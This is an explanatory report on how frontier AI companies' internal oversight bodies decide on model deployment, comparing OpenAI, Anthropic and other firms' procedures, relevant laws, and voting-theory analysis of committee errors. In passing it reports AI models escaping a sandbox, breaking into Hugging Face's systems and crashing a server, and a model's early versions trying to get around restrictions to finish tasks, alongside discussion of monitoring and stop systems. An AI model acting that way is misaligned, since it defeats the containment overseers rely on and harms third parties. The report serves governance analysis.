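# How AI companies' internal safety committees can make fast and reliable deployment decisions

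## What an internal oversight body decides, and why speed makes it hard

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. Before one of these companies deploys a new model, someone inside it has to judge whether the model is safe enough. Part of that judgment often falls to an internal oversight body, which is a group or officer with a formal role in deciding whether a model may be deployed. It may be a committee of senior staff, a single safety officer or a committee of the board of directors.

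The companies largely write the rules that such a body applies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies that twelve companies had published. Nine policies contain conditions for halting a deployment, and nine set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A model crosses OpenAI's biology threshold, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The oversight body still has to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough.

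An internal oversight body makes deployment decisions. It can choose to release a model to outsiders (external deployment), use it inside the company (internal deployment), delay it, or attach conditions.

### Internal use and external release

A company's staff may use a model long before its public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to the legal analysis *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which adds that some models may never be released. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe developers increasingly using highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight.

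Internal and external deployment need separate decisions because the dangers differ. Once a model is public, the main worry is often a malicious user. Inside the company, where the users are employees, more of the worry is about the model itself, which may have access to the company's code and computers and may act in ways its developers did not intend (a "misaligned" model). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, sets separate requirements for the two. For a model with "High" ability in cyberattacks, it requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. At the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards during development, whatever the release plans.

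That last provision became a practical concern in August 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute also says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

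Formal review of internal use came late. In April 2025, the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* still described the governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, asked companies whether outside safety tests had taken place before or after broad internal deployment. One company said that some had taken place before, including the tests for scheming and cyber-offence. Another said that outside testers finished only after broad internal deployment.

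In early 2026, Anthropic made different decisions about the internal use and external release of Claude Mythos Preview. Signs during training suggested that the model was unusually capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour internal review of a model's alignment before widespread use by staff. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on February 24. Further testing then showed that the model could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Based on this evidence, which it did not have when it approved internal use, Anthropic decided against general release and gave the model to a small number of partners for cyber defence.

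### What reaches the table

Members of an oversight body mostly read other people's work. OpenAI's procedure is a convenient example because the company has described it step by step in the framework and in a shorter notice, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The first document is a capabilities report, which gives the results of automated tests and anything that should affect how the body interprets them. The body can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack on the model by human experts or a laboratory study. The second document is a safeguards report, which lists the ways the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, and evidence of how well those protections work. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds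 of billions of dollars. The safeguards report also includes an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

Estimating residual risk depends heavily on judgment, partly because there are no past cases to count when a kind of catastrophe has never happened. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Tests also become less informative as models approach the top score. Mythos Preview scored at or near the top of many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests, so the company relied on trends in performance and on the impressions of staff who had used the model, evidence it called "inherently subjective".

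After receiving both reports, OpenAI's body can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The body is advisory, and the company's leadership makes the decision. An executive in a hurry can overrule an advisory body the same afternoon. A deciding body's vote is binding, so the executive would have to persuade it, unless the company's rules provide a way around it.

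### False approval and false rejection

Either kind of body can err by letting the company deploy a model it should have held back (a false approval) or by holding back a model that was safe enough to deploy (a false rejection).

Suppose a company builds ten models and scores each one out of 100 on a test of hacking ability. Five are safe enough to release, and they score 20, 30, 40, 55 and 60. The other five are dangerous, and they score 50, 65, 70, 80 and 90. The committee sees only the scores. If it holds back every model above 62, it makes one false approval, the dangerous model that scored 50, and no false rejections. If it lowers the cut-off to 45, it holds back that model but also falsely rejects the safe models that scored 55 and 60. No cut-off gets all ten right, because one dangerous model scores below two of the safe ones.

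The committee therefore needs a better test, because being stricter cannot fix the problem. Suppose specialists spend two weeks testing the three models in the middle of the range and find that the one at 50 can carry out an attack from start to finish, while those at 55 and 60 stall partway. The committee can now classify all ten models correctly, but it has waited two weeks to do so.

OpenAI's framework states the same aim in statistical terms, calling for tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models the test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. In the example, lowering the cut-off raises recall from four in five to five in five and lowers precision from four in four to five in seven. Changing the number of votes a committee requires for approval shifts the balance in much the same way.

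False approvals and false rejections seldom deserve equal weight. If a false approval could help someone shut down a power grid, a company might sensibly accept many false rejections to avoid a single false approval. False rejections still have downsides, and time affects how serious they are.

### What delay costs, and what haste costs

Delaying a safe model by a month amounts to a false rejection for that month. The company earns nothing from the model during that time, and its customers may leave for a competitor that has already released something similar. OpenAI's framework mildly reflects this pressure, since the advisory body is to keep its demands for further action as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

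Some of the loss can fall on people outside the company. A model that finds unknown software flaws lets defenders repair them, and each week that defenders don't have it, anyone else who discovers those flaws can exploit them. But attackers can use the same ability, which Anthropic gave as its reason for restricting Mythos Preview to partners working on defence. Some defenders got the model early, but everyone else with vulnerable software had to rely on what those partners did with it.

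Speed also matters for safety, because a slow body may fail to stop something that is already running. While a committee considers whether to release a model, staff may be using it and training may be continuing. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it. By November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. OpenAI can now halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

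But those 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If only a committee can give it, and the committee needs two days to convene, stopping takes two days and 35 seconds. A company has little reason to use the same procedure for approving and stopping, because a mistaken approval can do far more damage than a mistaken stop, which usually wastes some hours of work.

Deciding quickly also has drawbacks, as the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview illustrates. Automated monitoring later caught early versions of the model trying to get around restrictions to finish a task, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses monitored. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a reviewer who read a thousand randomly chosen responses would have about a nine in ten chance of seeing no such attempt. More time would have helped somewhat, as would tests that looked more like the model's real work. Anthropic judged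 this kind of review worth repeating and said it was investing in dry runs and more realistic tests to make later reviews more informative. That seems right, because the quality of a one-day decision depends heavily on what people prepared beforehand.

### The comparison bodies

Oversight bodies at AI companies have existed for only a few years, too short a time to show which designs work. Other institutions have used committees for decades to make important decisions on incomplete evidence, and four of these arrangements are especially useful for comparison.

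The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee. The seven members of the Fed's board and the president of the New York Fed always vote, while the other eleven regional presidents take turns filling four more voting seats, according to *How Central Banks Take Decisions*, Maier's review of more than 40 central banks.

The Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates by majority vote. Four members come from outside the Bank, and the Bank publishes how each member voted. Maier cited the committee as an example of best practice and thought other major central banks could improve their own committees.

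The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, consults advisory committees of outside experts on some of its harder cases. The experts hear from the manufacturer and FDA staff, discuss the evidence in public and usually vote on questions from the agency. The agency then decides and may go against the vote.

The FDA used a faster route, emergency use authorization, for the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. In a declared emergency, the agency can permit a product it has not fully approved if the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. The agency can later revise or revoke the permission.

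None of these closely matches a committee inside an AI company. Both central banks decide interest rates about eight times a year, so a committee that raised rates too far can cut them at a later meeting, though some of the damage will have been done. Its members also see how their earlier votes turned out. Maier also assumes a central bank with a clear target and effective protection from outside pressure. A committee at an AI company has a vaguer goal (OpenAI's phrase is to "sufficiently minimize" severe risk) and works for a firm that wants to sell the product under review.

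The FDA's advisers face a problem more like the AI one, since they too must judge a new product from evidence that its maker largely supplied. But they don't work for the maker, whereas the people who build an AI model, the people who test it and the people who vote on it may all work for the same company, and perhaps own its shares. Emergency authorization also differs because it rests on a public emergency in which delay leads to deaths. A competitor's launch date is not that kind of emergency, even if it feels urgent inside the company.

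These bodies' ways of running meetings and recording disagreements should carry over fairly well. Their tolerance for error should carry over less well, because it depends on being able to correct mistakes. The FDA can revoke an authorization and prevent further doses. An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once it has published them or a thief has copied them. One of OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track most closely is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", and making a better decision at the next meeting would not help against such harm.

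## Who decides at the AI companies today

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, receives the capabilities and safeguards reports. The chief executive, or someone he designates, chooses its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the chief executive can renew. These rules appear in the one-page Appendix B of the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which is one of the more detailed public accounts of how an AI company decides.

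### OpenAI's advisers and chief executive

The process starts when OpenAI plans a deployment that the framework covers. The framework covers every frontier model the company intends to release, and any agent that substantially extends what its systems can do, even if only staff will use it. It also covers major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, and small updates that turn out to bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. In unclear cases, the advisory group decides whether the framework applies. The group also approves the company's threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm.

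The chair makes the final decision on what the group recommends about the deployment itself. Nothing in Appendix B would stop the chair from recommending deployment even if six of seven members wanted to hold the model back. The framework doesn't specify a voting rule or the number of members, and it doesn't require the chair to pass on the views of members who disagreed.

The group's recommendation and reasons then go to the chief executive, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group. OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster", so it cannot block a launch by taking too long over its review.

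This arrangement is fast and makes one person clearly responsible. But the same person appoints the advisers, sets the safeguards' budget and staffing, and decides whether to follow the advice. An adviser who hopes for another term therefore has some reason to avoid disagreeing. There is no public evidence that this has changed a recommendation, though outsiders would have difficulty detecting it if it had.

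Appendix B also contains a fast track for responding to dangers that develop suddenly, not for launching models quickly. For example, if new evidence changes OpenAI's view of how safe a model is, the company can ask the group to process a report urgently while the chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

Employees have a limited check on these decisions. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and staff may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though some limits apply to highly sensitive information. An engineer who suspects that a launch went against the group's advice can use the summary to find out, at least in part, and can report a possible breach of the framework.

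### The board committee

The board of directors has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees the chief executive's deployment decisions. Under Appendix B, the committee can review these decisions and demand reports about them, but only the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

The committee gained power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, has compared OpenAI's conduct with each concession.

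Under the agreed terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require the company to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release. When the company's own directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only the mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests.

It is less clear whether each release needs the committee's approval. Not For Private Gain describes a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch report, Сизов (2026) says the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models. But Appendix B, which OpenAI has not updated since the restructuring, leaves that decision to the chief executive. OpenAI has not published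 the contract or explained what counts as "safety and security".

The difference matters on a tight schedule. Suppose OpenAI plans a launch for Friday and the committee has not met by then. If the committee must approve every release, OpenAI has to wait. If it can only intervene, the launch goes ahead unless a member learns of a problem and gets the committee to act in time.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" when he testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a business. He added that the committee had delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

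Kolter's sworn testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than give formal approval. The public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Kolter also spoke of requests, and even if a company grants every request, that doesn't show whether it would obey an order it disliked. Informal delays may matter more in practice, because a committee can postpone a launch by asking for another test, without anyone voting against the launch.

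### Who sits on the committee

Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He is on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may observe the company board's meetings. In September 2024 OpenAI listed three other committee members: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

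When Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026, Kolter was the only director of OpenAI's nonprofit who did not also serve on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards must oversee the company's safety for the nonprofit while helping to run the company as a business. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also head companies that are notable OpenAI customers. The restructuring terms partly address the overlap between the boards by requiring at least one more director who serves only the nonprofit by late October 2026.

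Paul Christiano may be that director. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI models using people's judgments of their answers. On September 9, Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee, but he did not mention a seat on the company's board.

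In the same statement he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He also thought that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The committee now has a member who has publicly given a high estimate of the danger, which probably makes an easy approval less likely. But OpenAI hasn't published how many votes the committee needs to halt a release, so outsiders can't tell how many colleagues he would have to persuade.

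### Which rules apply

OpenAI has had two rulebooks since May 2026, the Preparedness Framework and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. The latter describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

The new framework changes the decision-making chain very little. Before accepting a risk, OpenAI uses the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations to write down why the risk is acceptable and what could make that judgment wrong. The board of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees the risks for EU purposes. For everything else, the company refers readers back to Appendix B.

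Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. One of its complaints is that the new text doesn't make the advisory group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are good enough. That could matter in court, because California can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under state law, and OpenAI has designated the newer document as that framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The critics' worry about enforcement seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped using the group in practice.

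The older framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on August 18, 2026, it announced that it was still rewriting the document, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

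OpenAI has since published parts of a new approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement for the full framework by the end of that month. The people responsible for Astra therefore had to judge its safeguards while the company was still deciding what the standard should be.

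### Decisions that staff make earlier

Some important decisions never reach this chain. Before OpenAI paused training in August 2026, for example, models it was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4 the models crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming the tests three days later.

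These were decisions about testing, and it is not publicly known whether the board committee had any part in them. The framework allows OpenAI to bring a model into the formal process during development if the company forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk, but this depends on the forecast being right. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the escaped model because the company had underestimated what it could do. The same mistake could keep a dangerous model from reaching the advisory group.

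OpenAI has dealt with part of this problem by making the monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, although this takes roughly 20% more computing. A fixed requirement helps because the protection applies even if nobody has recognised that a particular model is dangerous.

### Anthropic

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the company may deploy it. They decide after receiving an assessment from staff, and they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

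This gives the safety officer more formal power than anyone on OpenAI's advisory group has. If both people must agree, the officer can stop a launch by refusing. But the officer is still a company employee, and the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic set it up so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company, and planned for it to elect a majority of the board within four years. The Trust influences a particular deployment indirectly, by choosing directors who can replace a chief executive whose decisions they think are reckless. That may shape how a chief executive behaves over several years, but it is too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

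Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, introducing version 3.0 in February 2026 with the stated aim of making its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risks from all its deployed models together. The August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a section on the review before internal deployment.

Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on April 29, 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic must get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the Trust regularly. These changes give the Trust better information but no vote on whether to release a model.

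Better information may be especially valuable because Anthropic found at least one model besides Mythos Preview hard to judge. In February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said it was "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Two careful people could read the same report and reach different conclusions, so it matters a good deal who makes the decision.

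The company can also change its own limits. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Its next policy extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The reason is sensible and the delay did little harm, but a committee that relies on a rule should know who can change it. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust. These changes are frequent, and Anthropic lists version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, as the fifth version that year. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and the chief executive decides whether to make them.

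An executive can also be stricter than the rules require. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can pause development even when its policy doesn't require it. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The same flexibility presumably lets the company end the pause when it chooses.

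### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers publish less about who decides. The details below come from their 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have changed since.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. When a model reaches one of Google's capability thresholds, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before external release and, for some risks, before large-scale internal deployment. Examples of such bodies in an earlier version included the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

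On paper, Google's review body makes decisions, while OpenAI's only gives advice. Google doesn't publish how the members vote or how they relate to the executives who want to launch, so outsiders can't tell whether the body is a strong check or a formality.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 leaves the deployment decision to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or to their delegates. Staff give them the test results and a recommendation, in which staff must argue that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out what the model can do. This duty is useful because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

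Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams review the residual risk, with help from specialists in other fields where needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relies on individual owners for the main areas of risk and doesn't describe a committee that approves releases.

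### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least every three months.

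The law lets each company design its own decision process. A developer could give the final decision to its chief executive, a committee or a single safety officer and still comply. But once it publishes a process, it risks a penalty for not following it. This can discourage companies from making specific commitments, since vague ones are harder to break.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes similar duties to publish safety frameworks, along with a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. A company will need someone with the authority to classify and report an incident within three days, even if its main committee meets once a month.

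Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Depending on the audits' scope, auditors might be able to check whether a company followed its own decision-making process. Outsiders currently learn about this mostly from company statements, leaks and court testimony.

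The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most specific about internal roles. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has declined to sign.

Companies that follow the safety chapter must assign four kinds of responsibility:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages severe risks.
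- Senior managers take responsibility for particular risks.
- An executive such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors that work, and cannot also run research or product development.
- An auditor or similar official checks whether the arrangements work.

Separating risk monitoring from product development is the strongest of these requirements. An executive who will miss a sales target if a launch is delayed is poorly placed to judge whether to delay it. But the Code does not give the risk officer a veto, and neither the Code nor the three state laws appear to set a voting rule for deployment decisions.

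### The chains side by side

The table gives each company's formal arrangement as its published documents describe it. "Not stated" means the documents discussed above don't specify the point, though the company may well have an internal rule.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Published voting rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, whose chair has the last word on its advice | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; under the 2025 restructuring terms, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | No |
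| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (May 2025 policy) | Not stated; the board and the Trust learn of the decision before it takes effect | No |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not stated | No |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not stated | No |
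| Meta | Research and product teams, with other specialists as needed | A leadership team | Not stated | No |
| xAI | Not stated; individuals own particular risks | Not stated | Not stated | No |

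## How the voting rule trades one error against the other

None of the six companies publishes how many votes it takes to approve a model, though the number greatly affects the mistakes a committee makes. A company can use voting theory to calculate how many false rejections it adds for each false approval it avoids by requiring one more vote.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theory begins with the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who in 1785 studied groups voting on questions that have a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. He assumed that every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right. He also assumed independence, meaning that learning whether one member is right gives no clue about whether another is.

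Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. If members are wrong more often than right, adding members makes the majority less reliable. When each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

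"Right 70% of the time" combines how often a member recognises an unsafe model with how often they recognise a safe one, and a safety decision depends on each rate separately. If one model in ten is unsafe, a member who approves everything will be right 90% of the time but will never stop an unsafe model. A company that praised reviewers for their overall accuracy would therefore be rewarding members who approve everything.

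The theorem also applies only if there is a right answer that doesn't depend on the vote. There is one when the question is factual, such as whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack. But whether the model's risks are acceptable is partly a question of values, so members can disagree about it even if they have all read the evidence correctly. Capability thresholds help because the company makes some of those value judgments in advance, leaving the committee a narrower question. The rest of the calculation assumes that members agree on what "unsafe" means.

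### Five members and three voting rules

Suppose a committee has five members, who each correctly identify 70% of unsafe models and 70% of safe ones, independently of one another. All five vote to approve an unsafe model only if all five are wrong, which happens 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Exactly four vote to approve it 2.8% of the time, so under a four-of-five rule the committee approves 3.1% of unsafe models. The table shows the results for each rule and the mistakes the committee would make over 1,000 models if 100 of them were unsafe.

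| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approving an unsafe model | Chance of approving a safe model | False approvals per 1,000 models | False rejections per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five (majority) | 16.3% | 83.7% | 16.3 | 147 |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 52.8% | 3.1 | 425 |
| All five (unanimity) | 0.24% | 16.8% | 0.24 | 749 |

Unanimity almost eliminates false approvals but also leads the committee to reject five out of six safe models. Whether it is worth requiring depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection.

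Moving from a majority to four of five votes avoids about 13 false approvals and adds about 278 false rejections, or 21 false rejections for each false approval avoided. The stricter rule is therefore worthwhile only if a false approval is more than 21 times as bad as a false rejection. Moving from four of five to unanimity adds 114 false rejections for each false approval avoided. Refusing every model would eliminate the last 0.24 false approvals, adding false rejections at a rate of about 622 per false approval avoided.

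So the company should use a majority if a false approval is less than about 21 times as bad as a false rejection, four of five if it is between 21 and 114 times as bad, and unanimity if it is between 114 and 622 times as bad. Above 622, it should not approve a model on these votes at all. If a false approval is less than about 4 times as bad, the company could approve a model with only two votes in favour, though it's hard to think of a serious safety decision where that would be true.

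Working in odds gives the same numbers more quickly. Before the vote, the odds are nine to one that the model is safe. A safe model is 7/3 times as likely as an unsafe one to win each member's vote, so each vote to approve multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each vote to reject divides them by the same amount. After a vote of three to two for approval, the odds are 9 × 7/3, or 21 to one. Four to one gives 114 to one, and five to zero gives 622 to one. The company should approve when the odds of safety are higher than its cost ratio.

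This version makes it easy to change the starting assumption. If half of all models were unsafe, the odds would start at one to one and the three cut-offs would fall to about 2, 13 and 69. If only one in 100 were unsafe, the cut-offs would rise to 231, about 1,260 and about 6,850. A company that thinks its next model is much more likely to be unsafe than its last should therefore require more votes, even if it thinks a disaster would be no worse.

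The cost ratio also varies between decisions. For a small update to a chatbot, where the worst likely outcome is some embarrassing text, a ratio of 10 may be reasonable. That ratio would be hard to defend for a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. If the ratio for that model is in the thousands, even five votes out of five don't justify releasing it. A single voting rule for all deployment decisions therefore makes little sense. A majority could be enough for routine updates, while models that have crossed a capability threshold could require four votes out of five.

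Choosing better members or giving the current ones better tests would help much more than changing the voting rule. If each member were right 90% of the time instead of 70%, a simple majority would approve 0.9% of unsafe models and 99.1% of safe ones.

### When everyone reads the same report

The example's least realistic assumption is that members make errors independently. Members of OpenAI's advisory group all receive the same capabilities and safeguards reports. If the testers failed to draw out a dangerous ability, the capabilities report will omit it, and all the members are likely to make the same mistake.

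A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their votes can still be correlated because of causes they share, such as evidence, training and professional habits. For example, five security engineers from the same team may make the same mistake without discussing it.

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, model the extreme case, in which jurors may interpret the shared evidence differently but have no other source of information about the truth. As the number of jurors grows, the chance that a majority is right approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Their example of misleading evidence is an innocent person's hair that the wind blows onto a crime scene.

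To apply their formula to the five-member committee, suppose the test report points the right way 75% of the time and each member interprets it correctly 90% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9, plus 0.25 × 0.1 for when a misreading cancels out a misleading report). The members' individual records would look the same as in the original committee, but the committee's decisions are very different.

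| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe models approved, independent members | Unsafe models approved, shared report | Safe models approved, independent members | Safe models approved, shared report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16.3% | 25.4% | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 23.0% | 52.8% | 68.9% |
| All five | 0.24% | 14.8% | 16.8% | 44.3% |

Under unanimity, the committee now approves an unsafe model about 60 times as often as before. The stricter rules still block some unsafe models, but mostly because someone misreads a report that wrongly describes the model as safe.

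The cost ratios change even more. A unanimous vote justified approval up to a ratio of 622 with independent members, but only up to 27 with a shared report. Five votes in favour now show little more than that the report was favourable, which only triples the original odds of nine to one. Even a thousand unanimous votes would not raise the figure above 27. In the journal version of their paper, Dietrich and List (2004) proved similarly that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt if the standard of proof is high enough.

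A second report from a separate team would help more than extra votes. If it were also right 75% of the time and its errors were independent, two favourable reports would raise the odds of safety to 81 to one. In practice, two teams testing the same model would make some of the same mistakes, so the odds would be lower. A partly independent report would still add information, and the committee could get one by having an outside evaluator run its own tests instead of commenting on the company's.

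Real committees probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Members read the same documents, but one may have used the model for a month and another may know of an earlier failure with similar safeguards. A company could estimate where its committee falls by checking how often members are wrong about the same models. If four members usually err together, the company effectively has a committee of about two.

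### Voting against one's own judgment

The calculations so far also assume that members vote for what they think is right, but *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that intelligent, well-intentioned members may not do so.

The argument depends on when a vote is "pivotal", meaning that changing it would change the outcome. Under a unanimity rule, a member's vote to reject is pivotal only when all the other members have voted to approve, because otherwise someone else's rejection already blocks the model. A member who cares only about the outcome should therefore assume that the other four have approved, and ask what that implies about the model.

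Suppose Maria, one of the five, thinks the model is unsafe. If the other four vote honestly and all approve, the evidence is four opinions against one, which puts the odds of safety at 114 to one. Maria may well conclude that she is mistaken. If her cost ratio is 22, she should still vote to approve.

But the other members can reason the same way. If everyone with doubts approved, Maria would learn nothing from the other four approvals and should go back to trusting her own judgment. In the stable result, which game theorists call an equilibrium, members with doubts approve some of the time, just often enough that a doubter gains nothing on average by switching votes. For a cost ratio of 22 and the five-member committee with independent evidence, they approve 30% of the time.

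The committee then approves 3.5% of unsafe models, compared with 0.24% if everyone voted honestly, and it approves 31% of safe ones. Under the four-of-five rule, members with the same cost ratio have no reason to vote against their own judgment, and the committee approves 3.1% of unsafe models and 53% of safe ones. Unanimity therefore does worse on both kinds of error. Feddersen and Pesendorfer pointed out that this can also happen with juries that must be unanimous to convict, where convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to approving an unsafe model. They also found that, under unanimity, a larger jury may convict an innocent person more often than a smaller one.

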